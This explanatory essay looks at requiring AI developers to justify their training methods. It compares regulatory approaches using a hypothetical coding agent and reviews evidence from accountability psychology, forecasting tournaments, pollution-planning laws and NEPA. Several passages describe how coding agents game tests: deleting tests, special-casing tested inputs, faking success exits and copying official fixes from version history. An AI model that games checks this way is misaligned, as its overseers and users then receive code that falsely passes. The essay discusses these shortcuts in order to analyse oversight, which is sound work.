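# Requiring AI developers to justify their methods: effects on organisations, and comparison with other high-stakes engineering

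## What does it mean to require a justification for an AI method?

A justification requirement is a duty to give reasons and evidence for a technical choice to someone who can question it. In AI development, the choice is usually about method, such as how to train a system, which architecture to use, what data to train on, or how to test the result. Engineers make such choices constantly and explain them, if at all, to colleagues. A justification requirement obliges them to explain the choice, often in writing, to a regulator, an outside auditor or a review board in their own company. Offshore oil operators, nuclear plants, aircraft makers, banks and licensed engineers have long had such duties. These duties are newer to AI developers, though the European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for continuous risk management for high-risk systems.

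The hope is that people who must defend their choices will examine them more carefully and drop the ones they cannot defend. Whether they do is an empirical question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

### Accountability and its neighbours

The word "accountability" covers almost anything good in public life, so scholars have narrowed its meaning in order to study it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined it as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum", such as a single superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum might punish or praise the actor, or veto a decision. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences is enough to distinguish accountability from simply providing information.

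Transparency alone does not meet that definition. A company that posts a technical report on its website has been open, but nobody is responsible for questioning the report, and the company does not have to answer anyone who does. Bovens treats openness as a precondition because a forum needs information.

Liability is different again, because it makes someone bear the cost of a harm and can do so without anyone giving a reason. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi's *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* describes a regime that consists only of enforcement as a surrogate for accountability.

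In AI, justifying a method can also be confused with explaining a model's outputs. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, observes that some writers treat accountability as a quality of the people who design AI systems and others as a quality of the systems. Explanation techniques help show why a model refused a particular loan. This may be useful evidence, but a bank could explain every refusal perfectly without ever having to say why it trained the model on the data it chose. Impact assessments come closer to requiring a justification. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, describe them as duties to examine and justify what a system does to individuals and communities. But because they focus on the system's effects, a developer could complete one without defending the training method.

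### A coding agent under five kinds of rule

Suppose a team wants to train a coding agent, an AI system that works on software by itself. The team gives the agent real bugs from public code repositories, runs automated tests on each attempted fix, and rewards the agent when the tests pass. Reinforcement learning then makes whatever behaviour earned the reward more likely.

However, a model can pass the tests without correctly repairing the code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known ways to do this, such as deleting the tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, or exiting early with a success signal. Researchers call this reward hacking, and training reinforces it just as it would a real solution. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents on mixed tasks, reports that models retrieved the official fix from a repository's version history and copied working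 code from leftover build files.

The team can therefore be asked to justify why it trains against tests at all, and why it expects the agent to learn programming rather than just how to pass tests. How much it must say, and to whom, depends on the rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by whether they apply to the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) also includes safety cases and liability. The rules below are invented, but each follows one of these types.

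When a regulator prescribes a method, it has done the reasoning in advance. It might order every team to strip version history from its training environments and lock the test files. A team would then have to provide logs showing that it took both steps, but would not have to explain why it chose tests as the reward. Coglianese and Lazer argue that such rules suit industries in which firms operate alike and the technology is stable. AI fits that description poorly. *Maco-RL*'s developers adopted similar safeguards, which seem sensible, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, warns that cleaning the environment beforehand is insufficient because agents may discover new shortcuts as they improve. A team could therefore comply fully and still train an agent that games its tests.

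A performance standard sets the result a developer must achieve and leaves the method to the developer. One possible measure is ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by gaming them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used it to compare models before and after training that rewarded such behaviour. A rule might, for example, cap the pass rate at 2%, and the team would report its score but not how it achieved it. The rule's value would then depend on how good the measurement is. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) consider a standard brake test reasonable for an AI-assisted braking system, but doubt that uniform tests can cover general-purpose models, which have so many uses. Because the test only substitutes for the real goal, the team could also game it, as an agent might, by training the agent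 to do well on ImpossibleBench while it still games tests elsewhere.

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its own risks and plan for them but lets the firm choose the measures. Coglianese and Crum favour this approach for AI. They would have firms document a system's uses and goals and identify how it might fail. One question they raise is whether the firm has meaningfully conveyed suitable objectives to the system during training. This question is central for the coding agent, because the team wants correct repairs but rewards the agent for passing tests. In its plan, the team would have to acknowledge this mismatch, list the shortcuts it knows about, state who reads the records of the agent's work and how often, and explain what happens when a reader finds a new shortcut.

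A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Offshore operators, among others, already write them. The team has to commit to a claim, for example that the agent is safe enough to propose repairs to the company's own software, provided a programmer reviews each change. It would then give evidence for each step of the argument: the environments contain no leaked solutions, a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, the agent rarely games unfamiliar tests, and reviewers catch most of what is left. If the company later lets the agent install its own changes, the step about reviewers no longer holds and the team needs a new argument. The National Academies' framework groups safety-case rules with management-based ones, and both let organisations choose their means. But a safety case, unlike a management plan, requires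 the team to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

If the only rule is liability after harm, the team doesn't have to explain anything before it trains or sells the agent. Suppose the agent makes a billing program pass its tests without fixing it, and a customer loses money and sues. Under a fault standard, the team must explain to a court why its precautions were reasonable. Under strict liability, it is liable for the harm even if they were. The prospect of liability can still affect behaviour beforehand. The National Academies give the example of building staff who put out wet-floor signs to stop people slipping.

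Of these five, only management-based regulation and the safety case routinely require the team to give reasons for its method. With a prescribed method or a performance standard, the team has to prove that it complied, and under liability it has to give reasons late, if at all.

### The choices inside any regime

Two rules of the same type can still work very differently. In *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, Mashaw (2005) proposed six questions for distinguishing them: who answers, to whom, about what, through what process, by what standard, and with what effect. He called a set of answers an "accountability regime". Plausible answers for the coding agent are as follows.

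| Rule | Who hears from the team | When | Standard | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed method | Inspector | At inspection | Did the team take the listed steps? | Penalty or order to correct a missing step |
| Performance standard | Regulator or testing body | Before release, then at intervals | Is the score under the cap? | Block release |
| Management-based regulation | Regulator or auditor | Before training, with updates | Is the analysis adequate, and does the team follow its plan? | Prior approval in some schemes, later penalties in others |
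| Safety case | Regulator or internal review board | Before use, and again if the use changes | Does the evidence support the claim? | Withhold permission |
| Liability | Court | After harm | Fault, or harm alone | None beforehand; damages afterwards |

"The team" in that table can include many people, which makes it hard to decide who should answer for a method. One researcher may have picked the reward, another group built the environments, and a manager approved the run, and some of them may have left by the time anyone asks. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual for their own part. The organisation is the easiest to find. Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate, but it requires someone to reconstruct who did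 what.

Companies also answer to many forums at once, each with different criteria. A customer wants software that works, a court applies the law, and professional peers look for sound practice. A review board inside the company probably understands the method best, but its members have the same employer as the team they review.

The timing of a justification matters a good deal for a training method, because a successful objection before the run means a redesign, while one afterwards may mean losing the model. Accountability in Bovens's strict sense is retrospective, with actors explaining what they have already done. But ministers may have to defend their positions to a parliamentary committee before meetings of the European Union's council, and change them if the defence fails. Bovens cites Denmark's committee as a very active one. A duty to justify a method before training similarly requires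 developers to defend their plan before they act on it.

Setting the standard a justification must meet is harder than setting the timetable. Lechterman argues that accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with principles already agreed on, and that it cannot supply those principles. If nobody has decided how much test-gaming is tolerable in a coding agent, a review board can still catch a team that never checked for it, but will struggle to say whether a team that found a little should go ahead. Lechterman does allow that giving accounts can be a first step towards such standards.

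Requirements to justify a method also differ in whether the reviewer can refuse it. A regulator can require approval in advance, through a permit or licence, or let firms proceed and punish violations later. Some reviewing bodies have neither power and rely on others to act, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves the response to parliament. For a training method, the practical difference is whether the reviewer can stop the run or only comment on it.

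### Judging the process or the outcome

A forum must also decide what it is judging. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the duty to give reasons as covering procedures, performance or outcomes. The forum can judge people on how they reached a decision (process accountability) or on how the decision turned out (outcome accountability).

Judging a team by its process and judging it by its outcomes can lead to opposite verdicts. One team might compare several rewards, read hundreds of records of its agent's work and write down its doubts, yet still have its agent damage a customer's software. Another might check nothing and get lucky. A forum that judges outcomes would fault only the first team, and one that judges process would do the reverse. Management-based regulation mostly focuses on process, while performance standards and strict liability mostly focus on outcomes. A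 safety case falls between the two, because reviewers assess the team's reasoning but expect it to support a conclusion about results that nobody has yet seen. The public ultimately cares about outcomes, but a serious failure may be rare or slow to appear, and a forum that waits for one learns little in the meantime.

### How a duty to give reasons could reduce harm

A justification requirement improves safety only if it leads people to look for evidence they would not otherwise have sought. What they find must then change what they believe about the method, the new belief must change a decision, and the changed decision must reduce harm.

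Suppose the coding team has to justify its reward to a review board next month. Someone reads 200 successful attempts and finds that the agent looked up the published fix in 30 of them. The team stops trusting its pass rate, cleans up the environments and retrains the agent. Customers then get an agent whose claimed bug fixes work more often.

Coglianese and Lazer give a reason to expect the search for evidence. Managers do not study a risk when they expect the study to cost the firm more than it gains. If a rule requires the study anyway, the firm may then find improvements that it wants to make in its own interest. Coglianese and Lazer do not assume that the firm will act on everything it finds, since some measures benefit the public but cost the firm money, and they suggest that regulators may have to require action as well. A Massachusetts law they describe requires firms to plan how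 to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but does not require them to carry out the plan.

The sequence can fail at any point. The person reading the records may explain away the thirty cases, or the team may put the launch date first. Even if the team does everything right, the retrained agent may find a different shortcut, a risk that *The Verification Horizon* suggests. The team might also have looked for the problem without the rule, because an agent that copies answers is a worse product, so only the searching it would not otherwise have done counts as an effect of the rule.

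Requiring a justification can also change decisions before any review, because, as Bovens notes, people anticipate the disapproval of those they must answer to and adjust beforehand. A team might drop an unusual method because it would be awkward to defend, without learning anything new about its safety. That could prevent harm, or it could just favour methods reviewers already know.

The requirement may instead change only the documents. The team trains the agent as it would have anyway, and someone writes a persuasive justification afterwards. Organisational researchers use the term "decoupling" for this kind of gap between an organisation's formal documents and what its staff do. It is hard to detect from outside because the finished justification, including the paragraph on reward hacking, could look the same whether or not the requirement changed the team's methods. Better evidence would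 come from the training runs that teams altered, delayed or abandoned, and from whether anyone read the agent's records before the team settled on the method.

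## Do people reason better when they must justify their choices?

People sometimes reason better when they must justify their choices, and sometimes worse. Psychologists test this by telling some people, but not others, that they will have to explain their judgements to someone, then comparing the two groups. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments of both kinds in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. In some, accountable people took evidence against their own hypotheses more seriously and made better-calibrated estimates, so events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. In others, accountable people put more into failing projects, were swayed more by uninformative details, and were more averse to risk and ambiguity.

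Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this literature and found that people think more self-critically when they learn, before committing themselves, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know and who cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement. They cannot simply tell such an audience what it wants to hear, and Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, explain that they choose carefully to avoid looking foolish. People who know the audience's preferences tend to pick whatever is easiest to defend, and people who learn only after acting that they must justify themselves tend to rationalise what they did.

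Few real arrangements meet all the conditions under which accountability helps. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". He added that people must respect the audience and must not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done. Even a diligent company review board could fail on both audience and timing. Once it has approved a few training runs, teams will know what its members like to read, and a team that has spent a month building environments for its coding agent already has a position to defend.

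### Thinking before and after taking a position

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested several of these conditions in one experiment. It asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew whether that person was liberal or conservative, and others knew nothing about the person's politics.

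Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a set of scales, and others marked their position first. Coders scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who thought that some crimes deserve it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. Someone who worked out how such considerations relate to each other scored 5.

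| Expected audience | Wrote thoughts first | Took a position first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face someone with unknown views raised the score by about half a point, but only for people who wrote before taking a position. When people took a position first, accountability lowered the score whoever the audience was, and they put their effort into reasons why they were right.

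Every accountable participant knew about the conversation before taking a position, so early notice alone was not enough. The coding team could likewise know from the first day that a board will review its reward, and still write its reasons only after choosing the reward. If the result carries over, the team should have to write down the considerations for and against a reward before choosing it.

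The improvement was modest, since an average of 2.05 is below the level at which a person clearly acknowledges two sides. Complex thoughts can also be wrong, and opinions on capital punishment can't be scored for accuracy. Tetlock's earlier experiments did measure errors, and in those, people who expected to justify themselves relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident when predicting how others would behave.

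Participants who knew their partner's politics shifted towards their partner's views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the average position was 4.80 with no audience, 5.49 with a liberal partner and 4.37 with a conservative one. The shift appeared only among people who wrote down their thoughts first, although Tetlock and colleagues had thought it might be a quick, almost automatic way to avoid an argument. They concluded that these participants had tried to see the issue as their partner would and had adopted some of that view.

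A team preparing for a sceptical reviewer might learn something in the same way. It might also just learn what to write.

Having to defend an earlier choice can lead people to commit more resources to it, as well as to explain it one-sidedly. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw on decision makers whose policy was failing. Those with little job security who answered to a sceptical board were the most likely to commit more resources to the policy. A developer that has already paid for a large training run is in a similar position, but whether writing a safety case has this effect on AI researchers is disputed. Tough questioning, which most people would prescribe for a failing policy, seems to backfire when the people being questioned expect to lose their jobs if they admit a mistake.

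### Process and outcome in the laboratory

Most early experiments found that people do better when they must answer for how they made a decision (process accountability) than when they must answer for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews several of them. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities when participants judged other people's attitudes. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that it made people less likely to keep investing in a course of action just because they had already spent money on it.

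Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no advice. Process accountability at least directs people's attention to how they are deciding. It may also calm them, because they know a defensible procedure will protect them if they are unlucky.

Even in that study, making people answer for their process had a drawback. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) point out that these people often considered more of the relevant information, but also more of the irrelevant. Someone who fears leaving something out has good reason to mention everything, so a reviewer shouldn't take a long justification as a sign that its writer has worked out what matters.

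Patil and colleagues doubt that these comparisons were fair. Participants under process accountability usually did not know what their evaluators considered a good process, so they looked for a way of deciding that almost anyone would accept. Participants under outcome accountability often knew the standard, such as a statistical model's prediction. Those who answered for their process also typically expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that someone values it, while those who answered for outcomes sometimes just received a bonus for being right. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may come from the vague standard or the more respectful treatment.

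Small changes in wording could matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to explain how they reached their conclusions with telling them they will be required to, and a friendly request to understand someone's view with an order to defend it. It is uncertain how much such differences affect decisions, but two companies with the same written rule could still run very different reviews if reviewers at one talk a choice through with their colleagues and reviewers at the other cross-examine them.

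### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and the experimenters knew the right answers beforehand. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) instead tested accountability over ten months on questions nobody could yet answer. They recruited 1,850 people, 94% of them with university degrees, for a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. They gave probabilities and written justifications, and could revise both until the question closed.

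The forecasters first took 90 minutes of training, which taught them techniques such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their process, for their accuracy, or for both equally. Some worked alone and others in teams. Everyone learned how the questions turned out, but the process group received monthly process scores and did not see detailed accuracy scores until the season ended.

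The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from behaviour that the website recorded: how often people forecast on each question, how many links they put in their justifications, how many news stories they opened and how many analytical comments they wrote. These measures had predicted accuracy in the tournament's first three years, which is why Chang and colleagues chose them. Forecasters knew the general approach but not the exact measures, which would have made the score hard to game.

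For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment read the justifications without seeing the writers' names or probabilities. They rated each one from one to five for usefulness and for how insightfully it applied the training. On average, about eleven people rated each justification. Few companies could review their own documents this thoroughly, and even fewer could first spend three years checking which habits go with good results.

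Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each option and the outcome, counted as 1 if the option happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives option A a 75% chance and option B a 25% chance, and A happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 2, and a 50% forecast on a two-option question scores 0.5 either way.

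| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | How often a justification changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the group held accountable only for results was the most accurate. The gap between it and the process group was about a quarter of a standard deviation. But these scores are for each group's averaged forecasts. The difference between individual forecasters was much smaller, at 0.018 points, and was not statistically significant on a second measure of accuracy. The gap may be larger for averaged forecasts because people following the same guidelines make similar mistakes, which averaging does not cancel out.

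Individuals in the process and outcome groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group pulled ahead on later ones, so a single laboratory session would not have shown the gap. Individuals accountable for both process and outcomes did about as well throughout as those accountable for outcomes alone.

The process group's result is puzzling because that group had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines, and in all three groups, forecasters who reported using them more were more accurate. One possible explanation is that people held accountable for following good practice become self-conscious about it and experiment less, as Chang and colleagues had predicted. Alternatively, careful forecasters may both use the guidelines and do well, so rewarding everyone else for using them adds little. A regulator could run into the same problem if it required all AI developers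 to write the documents that careful developers write.

Forecasters who were not held accountable did much worse, scoring 0.41, but this is weak evidence that accountability helps. They also received no training and no feedback on their forecasts. The paper's methods section describes assignment to these groups as random, but according to its results section, assignment was not random and the groups were poorly matched. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy scored 0.27, but the lack of feedback might.

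Process accountability did work better for sharing knowledge. When Chang and colleagues showed the justifications to other forecasters, those from the process group led readers to change their own forecasts more often than those from the outcome group. About 85% of all changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was the same whichever group the writer belonged to. The forecasters had nothing to gain from a particular answer, but a team that wants a board to approve its training run stands to gain from one, so its persuasive explanations may be less reliable.

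The tournament suited outcome accountability because, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, forecasters faced more than 130 questions with clear answers and could learn from each one. The coding team could get similar feedback on how often its agent games unfamiliar tests, but not on a rare failure that ruins a customer's business.

Where feedback is frequent, a developer could use the hybrid version. The team would write down its reasons and a prediction, for example that the agent will game fewer than 2% of new tasks, and reviewers would later score both. In the tournament, this combination kept most of the gain in persuasiveness without measurably reducing individuals' accuracy, though Chang and colleagues tested it only with equal weight on each part.

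### Simple and complex tasks

The early experiments and the tournament may disagree because they used different tasks. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people predicted something from several cues. In the simple tasks, each cue added to or subtracted from the result independently of the others, while in the complex tasks the effect of one cue depended on another. Process accountability consistently produced better predictions than outcome accountability in the simple tasks but had no such advantage in the complex ones.

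de Langhe and colleagues explain this by the two ways in which people make such predictions. They can work out what each cue contributes, or they can compare the new case with ones they remember. Having to explain the process improves the first, which works well when the cues simply add up. It does not change the second. The size of the effect also depended on how analytically people tended to think.

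The abstract of the original paper says only that the advantage of process accountability did not extend to the complex tasks. Some later accounts make the result sound stronger. Patil and colleagues, for example, say that outcome accountability improved performance on those tasks.

Choosing a training method looks more like the complex case. A reward that works well in one set of environments may lead to cheating in another, and an environment that is safe for a weak agent may not be safe for a strong one. If the finding applies here, a team could justify each component of its method sensibly and still misjudge how the components will work together. A form with separate headings for justifying the data, the reward and the tests would make this mistake easier to make.

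*Accountability systems and group norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) also varied the kind of task. Participants predicted how well job applicants would perform, either on work that required abstract thinking or on work that required orderly processes. The paper's subtitle names two risks, "mindless conformity and reckless deviation". Chang and colleagues cite it as evidence that people who are held accountable for following well-defined guidelines tend simply to conform to them, while people who are held accountable for results feel freer to experiment. Conformity is useful when the guidelines are good, but in AI development they may be out of date within months, as when an agent finds a shortcut that nobody had listed.

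*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments from seven studies, with 1,080 participants. Overall, performance did not differ significantly between outcome and process accountability. It was on average 0.09 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 in favour of process accountability to 0.21 in favour of outcome accountability. When the experiments were split by difficulty, performance was 0.48 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability on the six complex tasks, and 0.96 higher under process accountability on the three simple ones.

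This result appears to support de Langhe and colleagues, but the evidence is weak. Two doctoral students in nursing rated the complexity of each task, and they gave the lowest possible score to coming up with ideas for a new product. Moving one experiment out of a group of three could change that group's average a lot. The results also varied widely within each group. By the paper's measure, real differences between experiments rather than chance accounted for 92% of the variation among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones, so complexity explains only part of the disagreement.

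The data also have problems. The table of included studies lists one experiment with 80 people in one group and none in the other. It also gives a trial of a decision-making simulation the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament, 207 and 215, which looks like a copying error. Sharon and colleagues rate the quality of the studies as moderate and note that most of the participants were students. They had to leave out the paper by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, which contains one of the main results in favour of process accountability, because it did not report the figures they needed.

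The direction of the finding is plausible because different researchers found effects in the same direction in separate studies, but the estimate of 0.96 is not a sound basis for policy.

### From individuals to organisations

None of these experiments asked engineers to choose a technical method, and participants usually met their evaluator once, if at all. Employees answer to the same people for years and know what those people approve of. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions imply that this familiarity makes employees more likely to conform and less likely to criticise their own reasoning.

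Written standards have a similar effect. Patil and colleagues argue that process accountability helped in the laboratory partly because it was vague about what counted as a good procedure, whereas organisations usually tell staff which procedures are good. Staff can then follow a procedure they know to be poor and, if the result is bad, say that they followed the rules. A reviewer who wants AI teams to think for themselves may therefore have to leave the standard partly open, which makes it hard to treat every team alike.

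*Do the Right Thing* studied professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, the kind of meeting their work involved. Accountability could lead them to stress information that was acceptable to the colleagues they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Staff in an AI company also belong to groups with different priorities, so a researcher who reports to the head of a product team may justify a method differently from one who reports to the head of safety.

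Unlike the tournament's forecasters, people in companies can also often influence how others measure them. The tournament's organisers chose the questions and the scoring, so no forecaster could add easy questions to improve an average. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, which harmed the company as a whole. An AI team that answers for its score on a safety test might have similar freedom if it can choose which test to report or when to run it.

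The Mendoza School of Business, describing research on biased decisions at work, reports that accountability may have to be constant to keep bias down. It also suggests that organisations should be realistic about how consistently employees can suppress bias. By that standard, a single review before a large training run would be a weak form of accountability, since the team makes hundreds of smaller choices before and after it.

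The people who design accountability systems also have biases. Patil and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which managers tended to favour outcome accountability for groups they distrusted. Liberal managers wanted it for companies' hiring decisions, and conservative managers wanted it for public school teachers. When managers learned that people had cheated under such a system, those who trusted the group blamed the system, and those who did not called for stricter outcome accountability. Debates about whether AI companies should answer for their methods or for their results may partly be about how far to trust them.

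The experiments differ most from AI development in who can act on a change of mind. A forecaster who noticed a mistake could correct the probability alone, in a minute and at no cost. An engineer who discovers while writing a justification that the reward is flawed may need a manager to delay a launch and pay for another training run. The experiments measure whether people look for better evidence and change their judgement, but not what the manager then decides.

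## Does a duty to plan and give reasons change what organisations do?

A duty to plan and give reasons sometimes changes what organisations do. The best evidence comes from American factories, which cut their releases of toxic chemicals more in states that made them plan how to use less of those chemicals. The effect of other duties is harder to isolate. British companies that had to explain why they departed from a governance code often gave an empty explanation or none.

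Field studies can show what managers decide in practice. But governments rarely impose a duty on a random half of an industry, so researchers have to use other comparisons, each of which leaves some doubt about the duty's effect.

### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

In the early 1980s, many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Activists later came close to winning a ban on a broad range of chemicals, and industry negotiated a planning law to avoid one (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). The resulting Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires a firm to trace how toxic chemicals move through its plant, plan ways to use less of them, and report on its planning to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify that the plan is rigorous enough. Since the firm has no duty to carry out the plan,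 any effect must come from what managers learn or from pressure by other people.

Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, estimated the laws' effect using records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. She compared how releases changed at plants under the laws and at plants elsewhere. Because she compared changes rather than levels, a state whose plants were always dirtier does not distort the result.

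Plants under the planning laws reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means creating less pollution instead of treating it afterwards. An early version of the analysis, which Coglianese and Nash summarise in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, estimated the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds relative to comparable plants. Weight is a crude measure, since a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a carcinogen.

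The main weakness is that states chose whether to adopt these laws. A state with enough public anger to pass one may also inspect its factories more often, and managers in Massachusetts may have cut their use of toxic chemicals because they feared a ban would come anyway. Comparing changes does not separate the law's effect from the effects of other pressures that grew at the same time.

The plants also reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they handled in large enough amounts. A plant could therefore look cleaner by reporting fewer chemicals, a possibility Bennear examined. Better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures, according to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*.

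*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution prevention programmes cut a plant's average annual releases by 11% to 15%. This supports Bennear's finding only loosely, because the programmes consisted of technical help, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. The study also found that knowledge about prevention spread within industries to plants in other states. If the lessons of compulsory planning spread in the same way, Bennear's comparison plants benefited too, and her estimate is too low.

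Other attempts to change how firms manage pollution had weaker results. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing plants, some of which had adopted an environmental management system because a customer required it. Managers of those plants reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than managers of plants without a system, but no more in other areas. In the metal finishing industry, about 300 firms joined a voluntary federal programme and reduced their environmental impact compared with 1992. Many of those improvements came before the programme began in 1998, so the comparison with 1992 overstates the programme's effect.

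Planning also has limits even when managers take it seriously. Many participants at the conference behind Coglianese and Nash's article thought the largest environmental improvements require heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that a planning duty alone could bring about either. The paperwork also costs money. One participant guessed that a federal rule on planning for chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of management time a year.

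### Environmental impact statements

The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, places a similar duty on federal agencies. Before an agency builds, funds or approves certain projects, it must write an environmental impact statement that describes the significant effects and feasible alternatives that could reduce them. The agency may still choose the more damaging option. The Supreme Court has called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in an opinion that the law firm Rieders Travis reproduces in *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*.

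Congress imposed the duty on every federal agency at once, so researchers have no exempt agencies to use for comparison. They can only compare agencies with one another or with their own past. Serge Taylor did this in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, and the Forest Service, which sells timber. Both agencies had strong reasons to ignore an analysis that counted against their projects.

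Taylor argued that the statements changed projects when environmental specialists inside the agency and critics outside it strengthened each other. The specialists could warn their colleagues that a weak analysis would lose in court. The critics, who included environmental groups and other agencies, made that warning credible, and without their pressure engineers could overrule the specialists. The published statement gave the critics the information they needed to object, though they had little to work with if the agency had no specialists.

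This account of how a duty to give reasons could work is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how much the duty achieved. Public concern about the environment rose in the same years and might have changed dams and logging plans without any statements. Lynton Caldwell, the scholar who argued most persistently that the law made a difference, had also helped to design it.

In 1997 the White House Council on Environmental Quality reviewed the first 25 years of the National Environmental Policy Act and concluded that agencies often started the process too late for it to be fully effective. By then an agency may have chosen its preferred project, and its staff have a strong reason to write an environmental impact statement that defends the choice. In Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's study, participants who took a position before writing down their thoughts similarly tended to defend it.

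The threat of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to consider the environment, but also to write with a judge in mind. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects. In that case, the environmental impact statement for an 88-mile railway in Utah ran to more than 3,600 pages. An agency that fears losing in court over an omission will tend to include everything it can, much as laboratory participants who had to explain their process considered more irrelevant information.

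A federal appeals court still found that statement inadequate, because the Surface Transportation Board, which approved the railway, had not properly considered the effects of oil projects at either end of the line. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none on 29 May 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court ruled that courts owe agencies substantial deference in these cases, and that the Board did not have to study projects separate from the railway in time or place. The law firm Perkins Coie adds, in *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, that a court need not suspend a project's approval while the agency redoes a defective analysis.

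If Taylor was right, the ruling weakens the specialists, because their warnings about what a judge will reject now have less influence. It also lets agencies write shorter statements that a decision maker might actually read. Which effect matters more depends on whether agencies used the long statements to make decisions or only to defend them.

### Declaring a trial's outcomes in advance

Researchers who register a clinical trial record their method in a public registry, but they do not have to defend it to anyone. The record includes the primary outcome, which is the main measure by which they will judge the treatment, so they cannot later quietly choose whichever measure turned out best.

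That freedom can make a useless drug look effective. If the drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure, and a trial uses 20 independent measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

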